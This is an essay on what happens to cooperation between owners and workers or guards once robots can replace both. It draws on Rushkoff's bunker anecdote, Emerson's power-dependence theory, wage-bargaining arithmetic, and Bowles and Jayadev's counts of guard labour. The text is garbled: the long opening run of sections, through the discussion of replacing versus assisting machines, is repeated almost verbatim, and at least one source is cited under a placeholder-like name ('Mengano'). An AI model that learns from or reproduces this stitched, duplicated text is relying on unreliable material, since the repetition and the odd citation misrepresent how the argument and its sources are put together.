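# Robots as guards and workers: what happens to cooperation when the powerful no longer need people

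## The question about the guards, and what dependence means

Joint automation means that machines replace both the people who work for an owner or ruler and the people who guard what that person holds. Owners and rulers have so far needed both groups. Refusal, in which workers, guards or soldiers decline to do what they are ordered or paid to do, has therefore given bargaining power to people who had little else to bargain with. Robots that did both kinds of work well and cheaply would remove much of owners' and rulers' reason to bargain with them. Whether the strong would still cooperate with the weak depends on why they cooperated before, which sociologists and labour economists have long studied.

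The American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff gave one widely read statement of the problem in *Survival of the Richest*, a 2018 essay that he expanded into a book in 2022. Rushkoff had accepted a very large fee to speak about the future of technology at a private resort. There, five extremely rich men from the hedge-fund world questioned him instead of hearing a talk. One of them, the chief executive of a brokerage house, had almost finished building an underground bunker and asked how to maintain authority over his security force after "the event", the group's name for whatever collapse was coming. The men knew they would need armed guards against angry mobs, but they did not know how to pay them once money was worthless, or what would stop the guards from choosing a leader of their own.

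They considered putting combination locks on the food supply that only they could open, making the guards wear disciplinary collars in return for their survival, and using robots as guards and workers, if anyone could build them in time. Rushkoff told them to start treating their guards like family now and to run the rest of their business in the same spirit, which would also make a collapse less likely. Whether they would still have reason to follow that advice once they had the robots is a separate question.

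Rushkoff is the only source for the story. He named none of the five men, and *Doomsday bunkers, Mars and the mindset*, The Conversation's review of the book, notes that he did not disclose the location either. Some details vary between tellings. In the essay, the fee was about half his annual professor's salary, but in Hendrix (2022), *Douglas Rushkoff on the Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, he put it at between a third and a half. In Rushkoff's (2022) retelling, *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, one of the men had already arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on a signal. The question and the three devices are the same in every telling. Still, one man's recollection of five anonymous investors is weak evidence about what rich people in general are planning. The story is more useful as a problem to reason about, and it would serve that purpose equally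 well if Rushkoff had invented it.

Half of it is very old. In *Politics*, Book I, chapter 4, Aristotle explained why a household needs slaves. He counted the slave as a living instrument, like a ship's look-out, and the rudder as a lifeless one. Then he imagined tools that work by themselves, like the self-moving statues and tripods of legend. If the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves" ("want" here means "need"). Aristotle claimed only that the master's need would end. He did not say that the slaves would go free, or what they would live on, though people sometimes read the line as a prophecy of liberation. In the next chapter he defended slavery as expedient and right for those he thought slaves by nature. He was also thinking only of work in the house and workshop, while the investors at the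 resort wanted machines to replace their guards as well.

### Dependence and power

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) worked out what it means for one party to need another. He complained that people call a person or group powerful without saying over whom. The same man may dominate one neighbour and take orders from another, so Emerson treated power as a property of a relation between two parties, whether persons or groups.

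His definition of dependence has two parts. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can grant or withhold. It falls with how easily A can get those things elsewhere, and the cost of getting them elsewhere counts. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome if A tried, so it can exist for years without anyone seeing it used. Emerson then set the two equal:

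P(A over B) = D(B on A), and P(B over A) = D(A on B).

A's power over B is B's dependence on A. An owner has power over a guard to the extent that the guard wants food, pay or shelter from the owner and cannot easily get them elsewhere. The guard has power over the owner to the extent that the owner wants protection and has nobody else to provide it.

Emerson's own illustration used two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B, so A now needs B less. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate their games and that B would say yes more often than before, even if neither child understood why. B is as good a playmate as ever but has lost power because A has someone else to play with. Robot guards would reduce human guards' power in the same way, by making the powerful less dependent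 on them.

Emerson thought a lopsided relation could move back towards balance in exactly four ways. The weaker party can come to want less of what the stronger one offers. It can find another source. It can make the stronger party value the relation more, typically by giving that party status. Or it can close off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by joining forces with the other people the stronger party might have turned to. Emerson's example of the last was organised labour.

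The talk at the resort fits this scheme rather well. After a collapse, the armed guards would be the stronger party, since the owner would need them badly and they might not need the owner at all. Locks on the food are meant to make the guards need the owner by leaving them no other way to eat. The collars are meant to do the same through pain. Rushkoff's advice comes close to Emerson's third move, because guards who think of the household as theirs have something to lose by leaving it. All three change what the guards want or can get. Robots would instead reduce the owner's need for guards, and they are the only one of these measures that would let the owner stop caring whether the guards were content.

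Emerson also warned that balance does not mean the absence of power. Two people who need each other desperately are in balance, and so are two who barely need each other, but the first pair have much more power over one another. He proposed measuring how strongly a relation holds together by averaging the two people's dependence on each other. By that measure, a substitute for the guards weakens the relation as well as unbalancing it.

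### The wage bargain in numbers

Emerson offered no units, and he left the exact way in which wanting and availability combine as an empirical matter. Labour economists have a narrower account with numbers in it. In the standard models, as Mengano sets them out, firms and workers have to search for each other, and when a firm and a worker meet they have something to divide, because both gain from the match. The wage depends on how they divide it and on what each could get without the other. A simple version is

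w = b + β(Y − b − F).

Here w is the wage and Y is the value of what the worker produces in a day. The worker's fallback, b, is what the worker gets without an agreement, whether from another job, savings or public support. The employer's fallback, F, is what the employer gets from the position without this worker. The surplus is Y minus both fallbacks, which is the gain that exists only if the two agree. The worker receives b plus a share β of the surplus, and the employer receives F plus the rest. β itself is often called "bargaining power", but here the term has a wider meaning, the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by going without you. In that sense the fallbacks matter at least as much as β.

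Take Y = 100, b = 40 and β = 1/2. With no robot on the market, the employer's fallback is worth nothing, so F = 0. The surplus is 100 − 40 = 60, the worker gets half of it, and the wage is 40 + 30 = 70.

Now let someone offer a robot that does the same work for 50 a day. The employer could use it and keep 100 − 50 = 50, so F = 50. The surplus shrinks to 10 and the wage falls to 40 + 5 = 45. The worker still has the job and still produces 100. The robot may never leave the showroom. The same arithmetic for other prices gives this:

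| Robot's cost per day | Employer's fallback F | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | No agreement | 70 |

The robot replaces a person only when it costs less than 40. Below that cost, no wage suits both sides, because the employer would pay a person less than 40 and the person can get 40 by walking away.

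If the robot costs r, and r is no more than 100, the employer's fallback is 100 − r and the formula reduces to w = b + β(r − b), which no longer includes output. The wage of a worker facing a perfect substitute therefore depends on the substitute's price and the worker's own fallback. Getting better at the job raises the wage only if the robot cannot match the improvement.

In *Robots or Workers?*, Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, put this mechanism into a model of the whole economy. A firm that fails to fill a vacancy with a person can automate the position, and the threat of doing so strengthens the firm in wage talks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) called automation a "reliable fallback" in its summary of their argument. The threat that holds wages down can also add jobs, which the table doesn't show, because a vacancy is worth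 more to a firm that has a robot in reserve, so firms open more vacancies.

The row for a robot costing 80 looks suspicious, because a threat to spend 80 on a machine shouldn't frighten a worker who earns 70. Whether the robot lowers the wage depends on what the employer can do while the two sides are still arguing. If the employer can rent robots by the day during a dispute, even an expensive robot reduces what the employer loses by holding out, and the wage falls to 60, as in the formula. On a stricter reading, turning to the robot ends the talks for good. The wage should then stay at 70, because the worker knows the employer won't give up 30 to get 20. A robot costing 50 would still lower the wage, but to 50 instead of 45, because the employer can insist on at least the 50 that the robot would yield. The two readings disagree about the size of the cut and how cheap the robot must be to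 cause one, but on both, a cheap enough robot lowers the pay of people it has not replaced.

A bigger simplification is that b is fixed. That is reasonable for one worker and one employer, since the worker's other options lie outside the bargain. But those options are mostly other employers, who can buy the robot too. If b falls from 40 to 10, the wage with the robot at 50 is now 10 + 20 = 30. With the robot at 30, the price at which employer and worker previously could not agree, they now agree on a wage of 20, so the fall in b has saved the job. The number of jobs is therefore a poor measure of whether people have kept their bargaining power, because they may all be working on terms close to whatever they could get by not working.

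The formula also assumes there is a surplus to divide. *Inequality and the Labor Market*, a volume on employers' power over pay, describes the textbook case where there is none. Under perfect competition, a worker who dislikes a job finds a similar one at a similar wage, nobody can hold out for more, and the term "bargaining power" does not appear. The robot's price still caps the wage, because no employer will pay a person more than r for work that a robot does equally well for r.

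For guards, the formula has to also count whatever a guard could take by force as part of the guard's fallback. This ability to take things by force is a large part of why guards are hard to control.

### Power from position and power from organisation

The discussion so far has assumed that the worker bargains alone. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright separated two sources of workers' power, and most later writers have kept his terms. Structural power comes simply from workers' position in the economic system, for example because labour is scarce or because they hold a strategic place in a key industry. Associational power comes from forming collective organisations such as unions and parties.

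*Forces of Labor* (Silver 2003), a history of workers' movements since 1870, divides structural power further into two kinds. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment, or being able to live without a wage. Workers have workplace bargaining power when production is so tightly linked that a stoppage at one point spreads. In Silver's examples, a stoppage in one segment halts a whole assembly line, and a railway strike halts companies whose parts arrive just in time.

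In the formula, low unemployment raises b. Scarce skills lower F, because the employer cannot easily replace the worker. A strategic position can push F below zero, because the employer would lose money without the worker.

Suppose ten people do the job in the example, and no robot exists. If one of them walks out, the other nine cover part of the work, and the employer still gets 20 from the empty position. That makes F = 20 and the wage 60. If all ten walk out together, nobody covers the work, so F = 0 and the wage is 70. If their stoppage also idles a plant next door, at a cost of 20 a day for each of them, F = −20 and the wage is 80. Organising therefore raises each worker's wage by 10 a day, and being able to idle the other plant raises it by another 10. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) treats collective bargaining in much the same way. In its model, a firm that fails to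 agree with its workers loses all of them at once and has to rehire its entire workforce in the next period.

If robots are again available at 50 a day in any number, F is 50 whether one worker leaves or all ten do, and the wage is 45 in either case. A union can remove only its own members' labour from the employer's fallback, so it cannot remove the robots. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, finding that organisation can partly compensate for weak structural power but not fully replace it. It adds two further sources of power: societal power, which comes from allies and public argument, and institutional power, which comes from rights and procedures already fixed in law. Workers can draw on institutional power even when their other sources are weak, but somebody has to enforce those rights, which leads back to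 the guards.

New machines do not always weaken workers. Silver recalls that early twentieth-century observers were sure the assembly line would destroy the labour movement. It made the skills of most unionised craftsmen obsolete and let employers hire people with little or no industrial experience, so workers' marketplace power fell. But their workplace power grew, because a few activists in the right spot could now stop a whole plant, and mass unions followed. Production still depended on people, but at a different point. The case is a warning against predicting the end of workers' power from a single technology, and it applies to robots as long as production still depends on people somewhere.

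### Machines that replace and machines that assist

Whether such a point remains depends on what the machine does. A machine that replaces the worker raises F because it produces the output without them, while a machine that assists the worker raises Y because it is useful only when a worker operates it. Suppose a better tool raises the day's output from 100 to 140, net of what the tool costs, and F stays at 0. The surplus is then 100, and the wage rises from 70 to 90. The employer's share also rises, from 30 to 50, so the employer now has more to lose if the worker refuses.

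The same employer can often choose whether to automate a job or keep people in it. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025) models this choice partly as a sorting of jobs, in which firms automate some, leave others to people alone, and have people work with generative AI in the rest. In the model, firms automate more than is efficient.

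## The question about the guards, and what dependence means

Joint automation means using machines to replace both the people who work for an owner or ruler and the people who guard what that owner or ruler holds. Owners and rulers have so far needed both groups. Refusal, in which workers, guards or soldiers decline to do what someone orders or pays them to do, has therefore given bargaining power to people who had little else to bargain with. Robots that did both kinds of work well and cheaply would remove much of the reason to bargain with them. Whether the strong would still cooperate with the weak depends on why they cooperated before, which sociologists and labour economists have long studied.

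One widely read statement of the problem is *Survival of the Richest*, a 2018 essay that the American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff expanded into a book in 2022. Rushkoff had accepted a very large fee to speak about the future of technology at a private resort. There he met five extremely rich men from the hedge-fund world, who asked him questions instead of listening to a talk. One of them, the chief executive of a brokerage house, had almost finished building an underground bunker and wanted to know how to maintain authority over his security force after "the event", the group's name for whatever collapse was coming. The men knew they would need armed guards against angry mobs, but they did not know how they would pay the guards once money was worthless, or what would stop the guards from choosing their own leader.

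They considered putting combination locks that only they could open on the food supply, making guards wear disciplinary collars in return for their survival, and using robots as guards and workers, if anyone could build them in time. Rushkoff told them to treat their guards like family now and to run the rest of their business in the same spirit, which would also make a collapse less likely. How far that advice would still apply once they had the robots is a separate question.

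The story rests on Rushkoff's account alone. He named none of the five investors, and *Doomsday bunkers, Mars and the mindset*, a review of the book in The Conversation, points out that he did not disclose the location either. Some details vary between tellings. In the essay, the fee was about half his annual professor's salary, but in Hendrix (2022), *Douglas Rushkoff on the Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, he put it at between a third and a half. In Rushkoff's (2022) retelling, *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, one of the men had already arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on a signal. The question and the three devices are the same in both of his written versions. One man's recollection of five anonymous investors is weak evidence about what rich people in general are planning. The story is more useful as a problem to think through, and it would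 be equally useful for that if Rushkoff had invented it.

The idea of machines replacing workers is very old. In *Politics*, Book I, chapter 4, Aristotle explained why a household needs slaves. He counted the slave as a living instrument, like a ship's look-out, whereas the rudder is a lifeless one. Then he imagined tools that work by themselves, like the self-moving statues and tripods of legend. If the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves" ("want" here means "need"). He did not say that the slaves would go free, or what they would live on, only that their masters would not need them. In the next chapter he defended slavery as expedient and right for those he thought slaves by nature. He was also thinking of work in the house and workshop, and left out guarding, which the investors at the resort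 wanted machines to do as well.

### Dependence and power

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) worked out what it means for one party to need another. He complained that people call a person or group powerful without saying over whom. The same man may dominate one neighbour and take orders from another, so Emerson treated power as a property of the relation between two people or groups.

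His definition of dependence has two parts. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can grant or withhold. It falls with how easily A can get those things elsewhere, and the cost of getting them elsewhere counts. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome if A tried, so it can exist for years without anyone seeing it used. Emerson then set the two equal:

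P(A over B) = D(B on A), and P(B over A) = D(A on B).

An owner has power over a guard to the extent that the guard wants food, pay or shelter from the owner and cannot easily get them elsewhere. The guard has power over the owner to the extent that the owner wants protection and has nobody else to provide it.

Emerson used the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B, so A now needs B less. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate their games and that B would say yes more often than before, even if neither child understood why. B is as good a playmate as ever but has lost power because A has someone else to play with. Robot guards would weaken human guards in the same way, by giving the powerful an alternative to them.

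Emerson thought a lopsided relation could move back towards balance in only four ways. The weaker party can come to want less of what the stronger one offers, or it can find another source. It can make the stronger party value the relation more, typically by giving that party status. Or it can close off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by joining forces with the other people the stronger party might have turned to. Emerson's example of this was organised labour.

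The talk at the resort fits this scheme fairly well. After a collapse, the armed guards would be the stronger party, since the owner would need them badly and they might not need the owner at all. The locks on the food are meant to make the guards need the owner in order to eat, and the collars are meant to make them need the owner to avoid pain. Rushkoff's advice is close to Emerson's point about status, because guards who think of the household as theirs have something to lose by leaving it. These measures all change what the guards want or can get, while robots would reduce the owner's need for guards. Robots are therefore the only item on the list that would let the owner stop caring whether the guards were content.

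Emerson also warned that balance does not mean the absence of power. Two people who need each other equally are in balance however strong the need is, but they have more power over each other when they need each other desperately. He proposed averaging the two dependences to measure how strongly a relationship holds together. By that measure, a substitute for the guards weakens the relationship as well as shifting power away from them.

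### The wage bargain in numbers

Emerson offered no units, and he left the exact way in which wanting and availability combine as an empirical matter. Labour economists have a narrower account with numbers in it. In the standard models, as Mengano sets them out, firms and workers have to search for each other, and when a firm and a worker meet they have something to divide, because both gain from the match. The wage depends on how they divide it and on what each could get without the other. A simple version is

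w = b + β(Y − b − F).

Here w is the wage and Y is the value of what the worker produces in a day. The worker's fallback, b, is what the worker gets without an agreement, from another job, savings or public support. The employer's fallback, F, is what the employer gets from the position without this worker. The surplus is the output minus both fallbacks, which is the gain that exists only if the two agree. The worker receives b plus a share β of the surplus, and the employer receives F plus the rest. Economists often call β "bargaining power", but here the term more broadly means the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by going without you. In that sense the fallbacks matter at least as much as β.

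Suppose Y = 100, b = 40 and β = 1/2. With no robot on the market, the employer has nothing to fall back on, so F = 0. The surplus is 60 and the worker gets half of it, so the wage is 40 + 30 = 70.

Now let someone offer a robot that does the same work for 50 a day. The employer could use it and keep 100 − 50 = 50, so F = 50. The surplus shrinks to 10 and the wage falls to 40 + 5 = 45. The worker still has the job and still produces 100. The robot may never leave the showroom. The same arithmetic for other prices gives this:

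| Robot's cost per day | Employer's fallback F | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | No agreement | 70 |

The robot replaces a person only when it costs less than 40. The person can get 40 by walking away, and the employer will not pay a person more than the robot costs, so no wage then suits both sides.

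If a robot costs r, and r is no more than 100, the employer's fallback is 100 − r and the formula reduces to w = b + β(r − b). Output no longer appears in the formula, so the wage of a worker who faces a perfect substitute depends on the substitute's price and the worker's own fallback. Getting better at the job now raises the wage only if the robot can't match the improvement.

In *Robots or Workers?*, the economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco put this mechanism into a model of the whole economy. In their model, a firm that fails to fill a vacancy with a person can automate the position, and the threat of doing so strengthens the firm in wage talks. The model also has a second effect, not shown in the table. A vacancy is worth more to a firm that has a robot in reserve, so firms open more vacancies, and the same threat that holds wages down can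 also add jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020), the US government's labour-data agency, called automation a "reliable fallback" in its summary of their argument.

The row for a robot costing 80 looks suspicious, because the worker was earning only 70 and a threat to spend more on a machine seems empty. Whether the threat works depends on what the employer can do while the two sides are still bargaining. If the employer can rent robots by the day during a dispute, even an expensive robot reduces what the employer loses by holding out, and the wage falls to 60, as the formula gives. If turning to the robot ends the talks for good, the wage should stay at 70, because the worker knows that an employer who already keeps 30 will not give that up to get 20. A robot costing 50 still lowers the wage on this stricter reading, but to 50 instead of 45, because the employer can insist on at least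 the 50 that the robot would yield. The two readings give different answers about the size of the cut and how cheap the robot must be to cause one, but on both, a cheap enough robot lowers the pay of people it has not replaced.

A bigger simplification is that b stays fixed. That is reasonable for one worker and one employer, since the worker's other options lie outside the bargain. But those options are mostly other employers, who can buy the robot too. If b falls from 40 to 10, the wage with the robot at 50 is now 10 + 20 = 30. With the robot at 30, a price at which employer and worker previously failed to agree, they now agree on a wage of 20, so the fall in b has saved the job. The number of jobs is therefore a poor measure of whether people have kept their bargaining power, because they may all be working on terms close to what they could get by not working.

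The formula also applies only when there is a surplus to divide. *Inequality and the Labor Market*, a volume edited by Block and Harris, describes perfect competition, the textbook case with no surplus. A worker who dislikes a job finds a similar one at a similar wage, nobody can hold out for more, and the term "bargaining power" does not appear. Even then, the robot's price limits wages, because no employer will pay a person more than r for work that a robot does equally well for r.

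For guards, the formula's fallback must also include whatever they could take by force. Their ability to do this is a large part of why guards are hard to control.

### Power from position and power from organisation

So far we have considered a worker who bargains alone. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two sources of workers' power, and later writers on labour have kept his terms. Structural power comes simply from workers' position in the economic system, for example because labour is scarce or because they hold a strategic place in a key industry. Associational power comes from forming collective organisations such as unions and parties.

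Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, a history of workers' movements since 1870, divided structural power further into two kinds. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment, or the ability to live without a wage. Workplace bargaining power comes from working in tightly linked production, where a stoppage at one point spreads. Silver's examples are an assembly line that stops when one segment stops, and a railway strike that paralyses companies that rely on just-in-time delivery of parts.

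In the formula, low unemployment raises b, and scarce skills lower F because the employer cannot easily replace the worker. A strategic position can push F below zero, because without the worker the employer loses money instead of earning none.

Suppose ten people do the job in the example, and no robot exists. If one of them walks out, the other nine cover part of the work, and the employer still gets 20 from the empty position, so F = 20 and the wage is 60. If all ten walk out together, nobody can cover, so F = 0 and the wage is 70. If their stoppage also idles a plant next door, costing the employer 20 a day for each of them, F = −20 and the wage is 80. Organising is therefore worth 10 a day to each worker here, and being in a position to idle the other plant is worth another 10. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) treats collective bargaining in much this way. In its model,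 a firm that fails to agree with its workers loses all of them at once and has to rehire its entire workforce in the next period.

If the robot is available again at 50 a day, in any number, F is 50 whether one worker leaves or all ten do, and the wage is 45 in either case. A union can take its own members' labour out of the employer's fallback, but it cannot withhold the robot's. In *The Power Resources Approach*, Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, that organisation can partly compensate for weak structural power but does not fully replace it. They add two further sources of power. Societal power comes from allies and public argument, and institutional power comes from rights and procedures already fixed in law, which workers can draw on even when their other sources are weak. Somebody has to enforce those rights, which leads back to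 the question about the guards.

New machines do not always weaken workers' position. Silver recalls that early twentieth-century observers were sure the assembly line would destroy the labour movement. It made the skills of most unionised craftsmen obsolete and let employers hire people with little or no industrial experience, so workers' marketplace power fell. But their workplace power grew, because a few activists in the right positions could now stop a whole plant, and mass unions followed. The machines had moved the point at which production depended on people. The case is a reason not to predict the end of workers' power from a single technology, and it applies to robots as long as production still depends on people at some point.

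### Machines that replace and machines that assist

Whether such a point remains depends on what the machine does. A replacing machine raises F because it produces the output without the worker, while an assisting machine raises Y because it is useful only in a worker's hands. If a better tool raises the day's output from 100 to 140, net of the tool's cost, and F stays at 0, the surplus is 100 and the wage rises from 70 to 90. The employer keeps 50 instead of 30, and so has more to lose if the worker refuses.

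Employers can often choose whether to use machines to replace people or to work with them. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025), firms automate some jobs, leave others to people alone and have people work with generative AI in the rest, and they automate more than is efficient. A single machine can also both replace a person and make a person more productive. Suppose a machine costs 50 a day and produces 100 by itself or 190 with a person beside it. Net output with the person is 140, but F, the net output without the person, is 50, so the wage is 40 + 25 = 65. The person adds 90 a day to output but earns less than the 70 they earned before the machine.

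These sums concern one workplace. Across an economy, replacing workers need not lower pay. The worst case for workers is what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo called "so-so" automation, which displaces people across many tasks while barely raising productivity. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that current automation is better for workers than that. In its model of a competitive economy, automation can raise wages while lowering labour's share of national income, and it estimates that further automation in the United States would raise the average wage. But higher pay doesn't necessarily bring more bargaining power. The average wage can rise because capital is plentiful, while workers may have less leverage from withholding their labour.

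Whether equipment assists or replaces guards depends on whether one looks at the individual guard or the whole force. If cameras and alarms let one guard watch a perimeter that used to take ten, the equipment assists her and replaces the other nine. Her structural power rises because her refusal would now leave the whole perimeter open, but the owner has only one person to keep loyal instead of ten.

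## Guard labour and the problem of controlling the guards

An economy relies on millions of people to do what economists call guard labour, which is work that protects property and enforces authority instead of producing goods. The more of it a society needs, the more its owners and rulers depend on people who could refuse to do it. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) modelled why anyone pays for this work and counted the Americans who did it between 1890 and 2002.

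### Why an economy pays for guards

The model starts from promises that nobody can enforce cheaply. An employer can write a worker's hours into a contract, but not how hard the worker tries. She therefore pays more than the worker could expect to get after losing the job, hires supervisors to catch people slacking, and dismisses some of those they catch. The worker chooses the level of effort at which

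u_e = t_e(v − z).

Here u_e is the change in the worker's wellbeing from trying a little harder, and t_e is the change in the chance of dismissal. Both are negative. The value of having the job is v, and z is the worker's fallback. A better fallback makes dismissal less frightening, so the employer has to spend more on wages or supervisors to get the same effort. She divides the money so that the last dollar spent on wages adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on supervisors.

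Property needs protection as well. Suppose owners invest all their profits, and the state taxes those profits to pay for police, prisons and an army. The owners' wealth then grows at the rate

k = (1 − τ)π(h) − δ(h, τ),

where τ is the tax rate, h the level of employment, π the profit rate before tax, and δ the share of wealth that owners lose to theft or confiscation. A higher tax leaves owners with less profit but also with fewer thefts, and a state acting purely in their interest would raise it until the two effects cancelled. Its choice of employment is odder. When nearly everyone has a job, dismissal is a weak threat, effort becomes expensive and profits fall. When many people are out of work, more of them steal. The state would therefore aim for somewhat more employment than the level that maximises profits before tax, while still leaving some people without jobs.

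In this imaginary economy, everyone except the productive workers helps to maintain the existing distribution of property, and Bowles and Jayadev count them all as guard labour. The category includes supervisors, police, private guards, court and prison staff, soldiers, civilian defence workers and arms makers. It also includes prisoners and the unemployed, because the threat of prison or dismissal works only if some people are actually imprisoned or dismissed.

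### How many guards there are

Bowles and Jayadev measured guard labour at business-cycle peaks so that recessions would not distort the results. The figures below are percentages of the US labour force. The last column is what remains after subtracting supervisors and the unemployed, so it covers police, private guards, the military, defence workers and prisoners.

| Year | All guard labour | Supervisors | Unemployed | Everyone else |
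|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 1929 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 1948 | 18.9 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 1966 | 20.9 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 1979 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 1989 | 24.9 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 2002 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The total more than quadrupled, but supervisors account for about three quarters of the rise. More than half of their increase came between 1929 and 1948, when the source also changes. Bowles and Jayadev used the census category of managers and administrators for the years before the Second World War, and a government dictionary of job descriptions for 1948 to 1989. They found that the two sources gave very similar numbers in later decades, though this doesn't prove that they would have agreed in 1929.

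The figure in the last column, by contrast, grew more than sixfold up to 1966 and then fell slightly, because a drop in the military's share from 5.4 per cent to 1.5 per cent by 2002 outweighed growth in the shares of guards and prisoners. In 2002, 47 per cent of police, prison staff and security guards worked for private employers, up from 28 per cent in 1890.

The number of supervisors depends heavily on the definition of supervising. Using survey data for 1980, Bowles and Jayadev found that 19.7 per cent of the labour force directed other people's tasks, but only 10.6 per cent also had a say in their subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal. Their own estimate for 1979, 11.7 per cent, is near the lower figure.

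A more basic complaint is that supervisors are not guards. The economics site Econlib (2007) made it in reply to *Garrison America*, a shorter article from the same year where Bowles and Jayadev wrote that roughly one in four people in the US economy did guard labour. Econlib argued that if bosses only took what workers produced, firms could profit by supervising less, and workers could leave and become their own bosses. This argument partly misses the model, in which supervision raises output because people work harder when watched. But real supervisors also solve technical problems and coordinate work, as Bowles and Jayadev concede, so counting every supervisor purely as a guard overstates the total. Econlib also objected to including the unemployed in the total. Including them puts Spain and Greece, with their very high unemployment, among the most heavily guarded countries in the 2004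 paper.

The narrow count of guard labour, which leaves out unemployed people, prisoners and supervisors, is more useful for working out who could refuse. Unemployed people and prisoners have no service to withdraw. Supervisors could stop working, but that would slow production, whereas if guards stopped, somebody could walk in and take what they were guarding.

Bowles and Jayadev later moved towards a narrow count themselves. In the opening of their 2014 New York Times article, reproduced in American Vision Magazine's *One Nation Under Guard* (2014), they left out supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed, and counted 5.2 million guard workers in 2011. More than a million of these were private security guards, about as many as the country's high-school teachers. Bowles and Jayadev estimated that guard labour's share had risen fivefold since 1890.

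Newer figures suggest a level workforce. *Virginia Employment Trends*, from the US government's occupational database O*NET OnLine, gives 1,262,100 security guards in 2024 and projects 1,267,100 in 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in protective services overall to grow more slowly than average over that decade. *Employment Challenges Facing Security Guards*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, gives a lower count of just over 850,000 for 2022, so estimates of the occupation's size vary by source. Private guards still far outnumber the police, according to Grunwald, Rappaport and Berg in *Private Security and Public Police*. They mostly watch, patrol and write reports, and the studies reviewed there generally find that the work seldom involves physical force.

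The amount of guarding can change even when the number of guards stays level, because machines already do some of it. Bowles and Jayadev describe the trip recorders that US trucking companies installed in the 1980s, which logged a truck's speed and idle time. The company could read the log only after the trip, so the recorder was useful only for checking on drivers, not for directing trucks. Drivers with recorders drove more slowly. Self-employed drivers, who had been competitive because nobody needed to watch them, lost market share. No count of guard labour includes the recorder, and the 2004 figures also leave out the people who built it.

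### Guards and inequality

In 2004, Bowles and Jayadev compared seventeen rich countries and found that guard labour ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. Among the eight countries for which they had all the data, its correlation with income inequality was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they had no international figures for police and private guards, so the correlation covers only supervisors, the unemployed, soldiers and prisoners. They attributed the correlation almost entirely to supervisors, who made up 4.4 per cent of the labour force in Sweden and about three times as much in the United States.

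The 2014 article charted protective service workers in sixteen countries, and again the more unequal countries had more of them. The US share was four times Sweden's. The economist Martin Hart-Landsberg, who reproduced the chart, also quoted the article's comparison of American states, in which New York and Louisiana employed twice as many security workers, relative to their labour forces, as the less unequal Idaho and New Hampshire.

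*Is US inequality shown by the number of people…*, published by the news site Quartz, objected that "protective services" includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and that private guards make up only about a third of the category. The official US category does include firefighters, but the list of occupations that Hart-Landsberg printed with the chart does not, though it includes parking enforcement workers and game wardens. The objection therefore seems to apply more to the official category than to the chart. Quartz's stronger point is that guard jobs can multiply for reasons that have little to do with protecting the rich from the poor, such as more casinos, or sports arenas that worry about lawsuits.

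Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?*, proposed the war on drugs as a cause in addition to inequality. In their account, it erodes institutions and trust, which increases the need for supervision. A later chapter by Jayadev and Bowles, quoted in Phenomenal World's *Guard Labor*, suggests that European welfare states may need fewer guards because they give people more through social spending and higher wages. If so, spending on the poor is partly a substitute for spending on guards, and cheap robot guards would make spending on the poor less attractive. None of these correlations can settle what causes guard labour, and Bowles and Jayadev said in 2004 that their patterns were enough to suggest questions but not answers.

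### Why guards have power over the people they protect

The 2004 paper illustrates the value of enforcement with an example from Bangladesh, where the government grants fishing rights in inland waters to cooperatives of fishermen. Few fishermen can keep other people out, so they commonly sell the rights to moneylenders and fish merchants, who have clients to watch the water and can seize a trespasser's gear without fear of the law. The rights end up with whoever can enforce them, which raises the question of why guards, whose job is enforcement, don't own everything.

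Most guards own very little. CEPR found that the median American security guard earned $17.83 an hour, $6 less than the national median. The obvious reason is that owners can call on the police and courts, so a guard who empties the warehouse has to hide afterwards. US labour law also weakens guards' collective power by barring them from sharing a bargaining unit with other employees at their workplace. Employers have at times set guards and other employees against each other. For example, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the building-materials company Cemex used guards to intimidate its employees before a union election.

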